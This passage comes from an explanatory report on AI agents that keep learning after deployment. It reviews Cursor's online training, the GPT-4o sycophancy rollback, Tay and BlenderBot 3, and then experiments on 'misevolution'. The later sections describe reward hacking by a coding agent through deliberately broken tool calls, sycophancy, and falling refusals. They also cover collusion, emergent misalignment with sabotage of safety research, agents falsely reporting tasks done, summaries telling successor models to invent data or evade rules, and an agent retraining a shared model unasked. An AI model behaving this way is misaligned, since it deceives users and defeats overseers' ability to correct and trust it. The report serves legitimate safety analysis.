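Like Soar, these models learn during performance, without a separate decision to learn. Their update schedule is closer to that of Soar's episodic memory than to that of chunking, because they update on whatever text comes in. At 50,000 tokens an hour, the rate assumed earlier for a working agent, a batch of 16 tokens takes just over a second and a batch of 1,000 takes 72 seconds, during which Soar would store 1,440 episodes.

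The largest difference is that a Soar rule is still there the next day, whereas what a model learns through test-time training doesn't persist once the context is removed. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge this and classify test-time training as a form of learning from context. The repository agent's discovery about Redis would be gone on day 2, just as if it had stayed in an ordinary context window.

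Weight updates are also harder to interpret than Soar rules. An engineer can read a Soar rule and see when it fires, but a weight update is a large set of small numerical changes, none of which corresponds to a lesson such as "start Redis first".

Chunking stores the agent's own conclusions, but training on prediction makes a model better at producing text like what it has just read, whether or not that text is true. If the model reads a log in which a failure caused by Redis is attributed to the network, it learns to predict that explanation. Tandon's model also trains on its own output once it has written about 1,000 tokens, so it could reinforce its own wrong guesses.

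### Few tests on agents

Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text or retrieves something from it. The models are small, and Tandon's team worked only with base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions or trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems. The results can't show whether such a model would get better at a job over weeks of using tools, receiving complaints and correcting its mistakes.

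*Decision Titan* (2026) applies the Titans memory to offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose actions from recordings of past behaviour. This is closer to an agent's work than predicting the next word of a book, but the recordings are fixed, so the model's mistakes don't affect what it sees next during training.

*Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes agents whose memories are two stores of past prompts and responses. Although Hope inspired these memories, the agents belong with the frozen models that keep text.

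### From temporary to lasting weights

The simplest way to make the learning last would be to stop resetting the weights. Tandon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot's controller trained on video of its workstation and improved much more when it kept its weight changes. But a robot at one workstation sees a similar scene all day, so what it learned a minute ago is nearly always still useful.

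An agent's work varies more and lasts longer. Tandon's team prepared their starting weights for at most 128,000 tokens of updates, while six months of work at the assumed rate comes to 48 million, over 360 times as many. Their results don't show how the model would behave after that many. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position*, a conference paper arguing for separate memory modules, that test-time training is still prone to catastrophic forgetting. They add that putting the changes in a separate memory network only moves the forgetting there.

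Lasting changes would also make a model harder to serve. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that companies save computation by processing many users' requests together with one set of weights. With Titans, each user would need a separate memory network, and with Hope, nearly the whole model could differ from user to user. According to the essay, the first uses will likely be those where many people can share an update, or where a company will pay for a model trained continually on its own code and documents.

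Dorovatas and colleagues propose separating fast learning from lasting learning. While the agent works, its main weights stay fixed, and it saves experiences in a long-term store and retrieves them into its context. Once enough experiences have built up, the agent enters a quiet period in which it replays them to train the main model. These updates are infrequent and designed to be stable. The agent then compresses the store and discards some of it. The proposal resembles human memory. Behrouz's team describe human memory as having a rapid stage soon after an experience and a slower stage that replays it, partly during sleep, and Hope imitates only the rapid stage.

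This training should give the main model general abilities, and the store can keep the particulars. For example, the store can record that one project needs Redis. If the agent has met undocumented services in 20 projects, the habit of checking for them is worth training into the weights. The agent still needs a way to tell the two apart and decide when to train. Dorovatas's team suggest that designers could write rules for this or that the model could learn them, but they haven't built the system.

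ACT-R uses a merged rule only after repetition. A language agent could similarly keep each lesson in its store and train on it only after learning the same lesson in several separate projects.

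## Records of deployed products that learned from their users

Since at least 2016, companies have released products they expected to learn from their users. The records are case reports, and most of the details come from the companies themselves. Five cases cover most of the range. Tab and Composer are models in the code editor Cursor. GPT-4o was a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Microsoft's Tay and Meta's BlenderBot 3 were public chatbots.

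| Product | What changed | Signal | How often | Who received the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab (2025) | Weights | Suggestions that users accepted or rejected | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Users in general |
| Cursor Composer (2026) | Weights | Users' responses to the agent's work | As often as every 5 hours | Users in general |
| GPT-4o (April 2025) | Weights | Many reward signals, including user ratings | One batch release | All ChatGPT users of the model |
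| Tay (2016) | Not publicly known | Messages on Twitter | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| BlenderBot 3 (2022) | Text memories, and later the weights of a successor | Conversations and user ratings | Memories after each turn, weights in large batches | One user for memories, everyone for the successor |

### Code completion that updates every two hours

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next action each time she types a character or moves her cursor. If it is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Wrong suggestions distract the programmer, so Cursor trained the model itself to learn when to show nothing, instead of using a separate filter to block weak suggestions.

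In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance therefore gives an average reward of 0.15, and showing one with a 10 per cent chance gives −0.15. The model maximizes its reward by showing the first and withholding the second. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

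The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version no longer show how the current one behaves. Cursor therefore released each new version to users and trained on their responses before releasing the next. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests would arrive at the average rate, though many would produce no suggestion.

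Jain reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent, so programmers got about as much useful help as before with fewer interruptions. Both figures come from Cursor, which doesn't describe the comparison behind them.

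### A coding agent that exploited its reward

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. Like other such agents, it first trained in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026), a company post, explains that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. Cursor therefore added training on real sessions. In each cycle, which took about five hours, it collected billions of tokens from interactions with users, converted the users' responses into rewards, updated all the weights, and tested the new version for serious regressions before releasing it.

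Cursor then compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so readers can't judge how reliable the two smaller changes are.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. One way was to make a broken tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail the task, because Cursor's training discarded any example with an incorrect tool call. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the agent has a 20 per cent chance of success, a real attempt is worth −0.6 on average, while a discarded example counts as 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

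In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. The agent began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward before the agent largely stopped editing.

Cursor had deliberately built a similar incentive into Tab, which gets a neutral score when it shows nothing. That is appropriate for Tab because a programmer can keep typing without a suggestion, but someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug still needs it fixed.

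Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in training on live use, but also less likely to succeed, because real users notice when their work isn't done. The broken tool calls are a counterexample to the second claim, because users' reactions couldn't correct the agent while Cursor was discarding the examples. The company doesn't report how long either problem lasted or how many people it affected.

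Cursor also reports reward hacking in a later model, Composer 2.5, where it arose in artificial training tasks, so the problem isn't confined to learning from users.

### One model for many users

Tab and Composer learned from many users together, which differs from one agent learning from its own work. Suppose a developer tells Composer that her project's tests need Redis. If her sessions produce 50,000 tokens an hour, they would contribute 250,000 tokens over a five-hour cycle, or one part in 8,000 of a 2-billion-token batch. Her correction might make the next version slightly more likely to check for missing services in any project, but it wouldn't reliably make the agent start Redis in hers. The agent would have no record of the conversation and would still need a notes file to remember her correction.

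She would also receive changes she had no part in. If most users prefer shorter code comments, the agent may start writing shorter ones for her too. In one working day she could use two or three versions of Composer, none of which had learned her project in particular.

Pooling feedback from thousands of developers has an advantage for common problems. It provides enough feedback for a noisy training method, which a single developer can't do, and a lesson from one developer may help another who has never met the problem. Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Fewer developers would then share each lesson, but each agent would still not have its own memory.

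In early 2026, users usually responded to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to be less frequent but clearer for agents that work on longer tasks in the background, because the user will be judging a finished result.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

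OpenAI trains such updates with a mixture of reward signals, covering matters such as accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. An invented example shows how such an addition can change which answer wins. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model could be candid or flattering:

| Answer | Quality score | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
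|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The answers are the same in both columns of totals, but training would favour the candid answer in the first and the flattering one in the second. OpenAI believes something similar happened. It said in an early assessment that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI hasn't published how it weighted the signals, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

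OpenAI's tests missed the fault partly because none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its other automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it shared the weakness of the new signal. If users rate flattering answers highly, both will tend to favour flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because the people in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

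*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account of the episode, reports that users complained about the flattery. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to explain even small updates and to hold back a release that has behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

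The update was a batch release, one of several to GPT-4o since May 2024. The new version already had the fault when it was released and didn't acquire it from conversations that weekend. The case is therefore evidence about the danger of training on user approval, but it offers little evidence about the danger of updating continuously. A model trained on the same ratings every few hours would still face the same pressure.

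### Tay

Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young woman, on Twitter in March 2016, promising that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". The company took the account offline within a day, after Tay had praised Hitler and posted other racist messages. Microsoft first responded that some of Tay's replies were inappropriate "as it learns" (Fortune, 2016). A spokesperson later blamed a coordinated effort by users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (Spokane Public Radio, 2016).

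It isn't publicly known whether Tay's weights changed during the day it was online, though people often cite it as a model that its users corrupted through learning. PCWorld reported that Microsoft's Peter Lee didn't say how the attack worked. It also reported that many people believed Tay had absorbed the phrases users told it to repeat, but it didn't confirm this.

There are at least three possible explanations for Tay's offensive posts. Tay may have repeated messages on command, which requires no learning. It may have saved users' phrases as text and reused them in other conversations. Or Microsoft may have been training the model on new messages as they arrived. Repetition can't account for all the posts, because some answered ordinary questions, but a model can also produce such answers from its original training data. The incident shows how quickly hostile users can get a public chatbot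 to say terrible things, but not whether updating the weights made this easier.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and presented it as a chatbot that would improve through conversation. The title of the paper, *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), says that it "continually learns", but a footnote specifies that training takes place in large batches and that "the model is not updated online". Users could rate each message and choose a reason for a thumbs-down, such as the reply being rude or making no sense.

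The AI Incident Database's *Meta's BlenderBot 3 Chatbot Demo Made Offensive Antisemitic Comments* dates the first incident to 7 August, two days after launch. Fortune (2022) described a journalist's screenshot in which the chatbot repeated a stereotype about Jews and wealth. In an update to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta's managing director for fundamental AI research responded that users had flagged 0.11 per cent of the chatbot's replies as inappropriate. Users had given feedback on 260,000 messages, so that is about 290 replies. Training on users' conversations can't explain those early replies, because Meta had only begun to collect the data it planned to train on.

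The later retraining is better documented than anything at Cursor or OpenAI, because Meta also released data from the conversations. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. Roughly 30 per cent of participants were hostile or tried to trick the chatbot. Paid raters judged 66 per cent of users' messages to be good, compared with 83 per cent of the chatbot's. Training a smaller version of the model to imitate the users made it worse.

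Users' ratings were also unreliable. The paid raters considered 46 per cent of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate to be good, and 53 per cent of those flagged as nonsensical. Training directly on users' ratings brought no significant gain. The team got much better results when it used the paid raters' judgements and users' ratings to train a separate model that predicted whether a reply was good, and then labelled all the conversations with that model.

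Filtering out hostile users can also help. Shuster and colleagues describe a test in which half the users were trolls. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 31 per cent. Judging each user's whole record as well as the individual messages reduced the error rate to 12 per cent, because someone who gives one malicious rating tends to give more.

The successor, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for the original. But in tests on the smaller model, learning from good and bad replies raised general quality while lowering the share of safe responses in the most hostile conversations from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues raised that share above 99 per cent by adding examples of when to change the subject and when not to. Safety therefore had to be trained and tested separately from general quality. The paper appeared ten months after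 launch, which left plenty of time for such tests, whereas Cursor has to fit its tests into a five-hour cycle.

### Notes kept for individual users

BlenderBot 3 could also store memories without retraining. After each turn, the model either wrote a short summary to memory or saved nothing. If a user wrote "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!", the memory might read "I have a black cat." Before a later reply, the model selected whether to use a memory and which one. Users could view the stored memories. Shuster and colleagues describe steps for writing and retrieving a memory but none for correcting one, so the note could remain after the user had given the cat away.

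The coding agents described earlier keep similar notes, but their documentation emphasizes revision more. A user can edit Claude Code's notes as ordinary text, and GitHub Copilot checks its memories against the current code and lets old ones expire.

These features store details that an update across all users would lose, such as one project's need for Redis. They also keep a false note from affecting other people or projects. The documentation describes how memory should work, but doesn't cover how often the notes are wrong or whether agents improve by reading them.

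Personal notes can worsen faults in the shared model. OpenAI says that users' saved memories have made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence that memory does so in general. For instance, a model that already tends to flatter may be more likely to praise a user's business plan if its notes include that she is proud of it.

### What the cases can establish

A single case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Composer exploited its reward while learning from real users, and OpenAI released a sycophantic model to hundreds of millions of people despite extensive tests. People noticed Tay's failure in less than a day and BlenderBot 3's in two days, and OpenAI recognised its model's problem about three days after the release began. Anyone who read the output could see these three failures. A drop in how often Composer edits code is visible mainly to someone with data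 from many sessions, and a slower or smaller change might never become public.

The cases don't provide failure rates. Cursor could release about 1,750 versions of Composer a year at one every five hours, but it has described only two exploits from live training and hasn't said how many updates it made or how many its tests blocked. The reports are also biased. Journalists write about a chatbot that praises Hitler, but rarely about one that learns from its users for a year without trouble. Companies have an incentive to play down their own products' failures, and Cursor disclosed the exploits after it had fixed them.

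The cases also can't show whether freezing the models would have prevented the failures. GPT-4o and BlenderBot 3 both failed while their weights weren't changing through use, and nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay's were. OpenAI might have avoided its failure by leaving out the new rating signal while keeping the same release schedule, or by testing for sycophancy first. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare a learning system with a frozen copy under the same conditions, as controlled studies of behaviour change try to do.

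## Experiments on how behaviour changes when agents keep learning

Researchers can test an agent, let it learn, and then repeat the test. The companies behind those products rarely did this in public. In several such experiments, agents became less safe even though nobody had given them anything harmful to learn from. Other experiments deliberately used bad training examples or planted malicious material.

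### Training on self-made problems

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that has unintended and harmful results. They studied four parts of an agent that can change: the model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (how the agent arranges its calls to the model).

To study changes to the weights, the team used Absolute-Zero, a training method in which a model invents and solves coding problems. A program runs the code to check each answer, so the method needs no problems written by people. The team compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. One test, HarmBench, measures how often a model responds safely to 400 harmful requests. Another, RedCode-Gen, measures how often it refuses 160 requests for malicious software. The team gave RedCode-Gen only to the two coding models.

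| Model | Safe responses on HarmBench, before and after (%) | Refusals on RedCode-Gen, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, general | 64.0 → 59.5 | – |
| 14 billion weights, general | 64.8 → 57.0 | – |
| 7 billion weights, coding | 70.5 → 63.5 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14 billion weights, coding | 66.5 → 60.8 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious software before training and one afterwards, although the problems the models made for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful. Refusals probably fell because training rewarded the models for solving coding problems and never for declining one. That would also explain why refusals fell most on requests for code.

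When the team repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. But the models were already weak on safety before the training, and a before-and-after comparison can't show that self-training caused the decline. Training on ordinary coding problems chosen by people might also have reduced the models' refusals.

SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trains on tasks it generates from its own recent failures. After this training, it completed an unsafe action in 55.3 per cent of risky test tasks, up from 39.5 per cent. The original agent refused harmful instructions, but the trained agent began inserting a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers. The unsafe share rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent on tasks involving phishing websites, but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent on tasks involving CAPTCHAs,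 the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

Shao's team also added a short round of safety training after the self-training. In the smaller general model, this raised the share of safe responses on HarmBench from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, recovering 13 of the 18 safe responses the model had lost.

### Stored lessons that weaken refusals

An agent's behaviour can change just as much when its weights stay fixed. SE-Agent is a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a far larger model than those in the training experiment, and let it collect strategies over three rounds of fixing real software bugs. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4 per cent of the 160 requests for malicious software, down from 99.4 per cent.

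The fall in refusals overstates the harm, because some attempts to comply failed. Successful compliance rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent of requests, and in a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9 per cent and cut successful compliance to 13.1 per cent. This one instruction helped, but the agent still complied successfully with far more requests than it had at the start.

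Another experiment looked at what agents learn from ratings. The team wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one medical case, the agent's memory favoured calming patients down. When a user reported being shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the history against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases. None did so without the memory. Telling the models to treat memories as references reduced the average rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

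These histories were handmade, so they show that a model will follow a misleading record but not how often a working agent would build up such a record on its own. The team came closer to measuring this by following a simulated customer-service agent through 100 conversations. Its behaviour on ten test requests was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The logs point to a single recent conversation as a plausible cause. In it, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because, with only ten test requests, each answer moves the result by ten percentage points.

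### When breaking the rules pays

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, suggest that such changes can reinforce themselves. If an agent breaks a rule and earns a high reward, the record of that success makes it more likely to break the rule again. In their experiments the weights never changed. The agent's history $H$ simply gained its latest decision $d_r$ and reward $R_r$ after each round, and went back into the context:

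$$H_r = H_{r-1} \cup (d_r, R_r)$$

They first tested a harmless rule. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to use a coding tool for maths problems, then gave it easy problems that it could usually solve without the tool. Using the tool cost 0.7 units, and reasoning alone cost 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth its extra 0.5 units only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by enough:

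$$\frac{0.5}{1.2} \approx 42 \text{ percentage points (easy)}, \qquad \frac{0.5}{5} = 10 \text{ percentage points (hard)}$$

The agents sensibly skipped the tool on easy problems, but after five rounds they also skipped it on hard ones. The table compares the untrained model with one version trained by GRPO and another trained by DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

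| Version | Tool use on hard problems, before and after (%) | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 45.2 → 24.8 | 54.8 → 50.3 |
| DPO | 59.2 → 28.7 | 62.4 → 49.0 |
| GRPO | 57.3 → 17.2 | 59.2 → 45.2 |

Both trained versions did better than the untrained model at first but worse by the end. An agent that stops using a calculator is careless rather than dangerous, though Han's team count this result as a loss of alignment. It more closely resembles the Apple experiment in which agents with past attempts in context stopped checking the database.

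The next experiment was about collusion. Eight agents played a game in which each decided whether to collude, and everyone then saw what the others had done. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by a fifth. If too few did, colluders lost a fifth, and agents that stayed out kept what they had. For an agent that expects collusion to succeed with probability $p$, colluding multiplies its capital on average by

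$$1.2p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 + 0.4p$$

This is above 1 only when $p$ is above one half, so seeing the others succeed once can be enough to change the best choice. When success required four colluders, DPO training had reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8 per cent to 57.1 per cent, and GRPO training had reduced it to 35.7 per cent. The rates rose again over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough for success. In one run with the GRPO model, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

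When collusion needed six or eight agents to succeed, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often to almost nothing. The agents learned in the same way in both settings, but breaking the rule benefited them in only one.

Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer limited protection against tipping, but their third experiment is an exception. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. An agent committed a violation if it failed to propose a move in its assigned direction. Violations became more common in the untrained model and in GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed rare in the model trained with DPO. The effects of training can therefore last through at least a short series of misleading rewards.

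### Reused tools and rearranged workflows

Some agents write their own tools and save them for later. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data. The agent later used the same tool on medical records without checking whether it was adequate for them. The tool worked as written, but it left in the patients' ages and postal codes, which can also identify people.

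The team tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool made for a harmless first task could cause a security problem in the second. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks were unsafe, ranging from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. These figures don't isolate the effect of reusing tools, because an agent writing a new tool for the second task might make the same mistake. A fair comparison would also need the failure rate for new tools.

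The workflow experiment used AFlow, which rearranges an agent's calls to its model to improve its test scores. After 20 rounds of optimisation on coding problems, the best workflow had the model write three answers and then combined them into one, favouring the more detailed answers. This workflow looked harmless, but the agent refused 5.6 per cent of requests for malicious software, down from 36.3 per cent.

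Simple arithmetic can account for most of this fall. Suppose the model refuses each time with a probability of 0.363 and the workflow refuses only if all three answers are refusals:

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That gives a refusal rate of 4.8 per cent, close to the measured figure, without any change in the model. The calculation is rough because a model tends to answer the same request the same way, so the three answers aren't independent. But it shows how a sensible method for improving code can also bypass refusals. Adding a safety instruction to the step that combines the answers raised the refusal rate only to 13.1 per cent.

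### Narrow training with broad effects

So far the harm has been fairly close to what the agent practised, but in emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour affects a model's conduct in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after fine-tuning models on insecure code. Shao and colleagues point out that Betley's team chose those examples deliberately, whereas misevolution happens without anyone selecting unsafe data.

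In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven. After narrow training, a model may answer some test questions much worse than others. The team varied the learning schedule to look for a version that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question, measured before the narrow training, helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This might help developers decide which questions to retest after an update, though only among questions someone has already thought of.

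Learning to exploit rewards can have similar effects. *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, summarises research on models that had learned to cheat their reward signals in training. The models also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with hostile inputs and sabotaged safety research. When one worked on a research codebase as a coding agent, 12 per cent of interactions included deliberate sabotage that would make further misalignment harder to detect. The post doesn't name the study, but the description matches one that Anthropic published in November 2025.

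Both findings matter for agents that train on their own outcomes, because nobody reviews each example before the agent learns from it. Suppose the repository agent earns a reward whenever the tests pass, and it makes a failing test pass by deleting the check that failed. A training method that reinforces successful attempts will reinforce this one too, so the developer will have unintentionally trained her agent on an example of dishonest work. If this training generalizes as it did in these studies, the agent might also become less honest about what it has finished.

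Neither study followed a deployed agent as it continued to learn, so it is still unclear whether this would happen in practice. Betley's team trained on a concentrated set of bad examples, whereas a working agent might produce one exploit among thousands of legitimate fixes. Composer's deliberately broken tool calls show that such exploits occur in live training, but not that they change the agent's other behaviour.

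### Harmful material from documents, users and other agents

An agent that saves what it reads can save text an attacker wrote. It might then act on that text weeks later, in a different task, without the attacker having to be present.

Shao and colleagues tested this with outside software. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 27 samples (7.28 per cent), and two models refused only one each. When the instructions asked the model to assess safety first, the refusal rate rose to 69.0 per cent for the most cautious model and 68.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so both still let through nearly a third of the malicious samples. A warning can also make a model reject harmless projects, so its practical value depends on how often that happens.

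In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had persistent memory and could run commands on a computer. Some researchers behaved like ordinary users, while others tried to cause trouble. The 11 resulting case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and picked up unsafe practices from one another. Some agents also reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise, and a later session that relied on such a report would start from a false belief. The case studies show that these failures can happen, but they don't measure how often.

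Many defences check material before the agent saves or uses it. The banking memory described earlier kept nothing until the result of a conversation was known, and GitHub's assistant compares each memory with the current code. For tools, Shao's team propose an automatic scan before an agent saves one, then a check by a second model of whether it is safe in each new setting, but they didn't test this. Comparing a memory with the code can reveal a false claim about the code, but not a false claim that a user asked the agent to send reports to a new address.

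The misleading material can also come from the model itself. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes summaries that OpenAI's models wrote when long tasks had filled the context. Some contained instructions to hide problems. In one, a model that couldn't find the data for a financial table advised its successor to make up plausible numbers and mention this only if the user asked. A search of training data found 27 summaries in which a model urged the next one to get around its rules. OpenAI says it has since fixed the problem.

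An instruction that a model writes into its summary doesn't always affect later behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes a case in which a model's summary of a coding task said the model was free from the duties of an assistant. The model resumed work without mentioning the instruction, and its behaviour didn't observably change. In another case, reported by Origo, the next model followed the instruction. The count of 27 summaries doesn't show how common the behaviour is because it isn't a rate.

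### Reading, undoing, tracing and containing a change

OpenAI could find those summaries because they were text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), separates an agent's model from the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. That division matters a lot when someone has to repair an agent that has learned something harmful.

| | Notes | Weights |
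|---|---|---|
| Can a person read the change? | Yes, although its effect may not be obvious | No, she can only test how the model behaves |
| Can she undo it? | Yes, by deleting the note and anything based on it | Yes, by restoring an earlier copy or removing an adapter, which also removes other lessons |
| Can she trace its source? | Yes, if each note records the session it came from | Usually only to a batch of training examples |
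| Can she stop it spreading to other users? | Yes, by keeping each user's notes separate | Only if users have separate weights or adapters |

People can read a change and still not recognise that it is harmful. A manager might approve a note that customers like refunds, since it is true. AFlow's workflow also looked harmless, and Shao and colleagues discovered its effect on refusals only by testing it. Agents with readable notes therefore need the same behavioural tests as agents with new weights.

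Changes are also hard to undo. If the customer-service agent has been giving unjustified refunds for a week, deleting the note won't recover the money, and the agent may have written other notes based on those conversations. If the change is in the agent's weights, more training might remove the fault and keep the week's useful lessons, but in the Absolute-Zero experiment it repaired only part of the damage. Shao's team recommend keeping a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself, saved versions known to be safe, and a tested way to return to them. They also recommend running safety tests before any change takes effect, because tests run before release don't cover later changes.

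Their two experiments over time differ in how easily a change in behaviour can be traced to its cause. In the customer-service agent, the change could be traced through the logs to one refund and one high rating. In the models that trained on their own problems, safety declined over 200 steps, and no single event explained the decline. An engineer could keep every training example and still not know which ones had weakened the refusals.

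A change to a model's weights spreads most widely when several programs use the same model. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the AI security company Irregular, describes a coding agent that retrained the model it shared with an application without being asked. The change affected every service that ran on that model. Notes can also spread if agents share a store or copy from one another, but an administrator can restrict access to a store without retraining anything.

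Notes are easier to manage on all four points, but they don't necessarily do less damage. On the same set of requests for malicious software, stored strategies reduced refusals by 45 percentage points, while self-training reduced them by about 31 and 28 points in the two coding models. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and the two coding models refused few requests before self-training. Self-training removed nearly all of those refusals, while the agent with notes kept more than half of its own.

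### When learning keeps an agent safe

Learning can also make an agent safer. In the collusion game, agents gave up colluding when it failed. The defender in *CLaaS* got much better at following its rules after training on its own encounters with attackers, and Meta's researchers used further training to make their chatbot safer in hostile conversations. In each case, the feedback favoured the behaviour people wanted, whereas in the experiments where safety declined, the feedback rewarded something else, such as working code or a high rating.

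An agent that can learn can also take correction from the people it works for. If a manager tells the customer-service agent to stop giving refunds without a reason, it can save the instruction and follow it the next day. A frozen agent without notes would need the same correction in every session until its maker released a new version. But the agent that learns may also be learning from customers' ratings, which arrive far more often than the manager's corrections.

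A second reply is that researchers provoked many of these failures or used small models. Han's team designed rewards that sometimes favoured breaking the rules, and their main models had only 4 and 8 billion weights. In the tool experiment by Shao and colleagues, the instructions offered the agent an unrealistic incentive, $1,000,000 for a correct answer. These are good reasons not to treat the percentages as forecasts for deployed products, but weaker reasons to dismiss the failures altogether. The memory experiments used some of the best models of 2025, and real customers do give high ratings for refunds they shouldn't have received.

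Model quality made a difference in the experiment with past ratings, where GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe responses. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest despite its strong general abilities, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at judging whether to rely on its own history.

Freezing the weights doesn't keep an agent from being misled. The weights were fixed in all of Han's experiments and in the refund case, and the models that accepted malicious projects did so the first time they saw them, before any learning. A frozen model that starts each session with an empty context returns to its original state, but if it keeps notes, a bad lesson can last as long as a useful one.

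## Why deployed systems are frozen, and the rules for those that adapt

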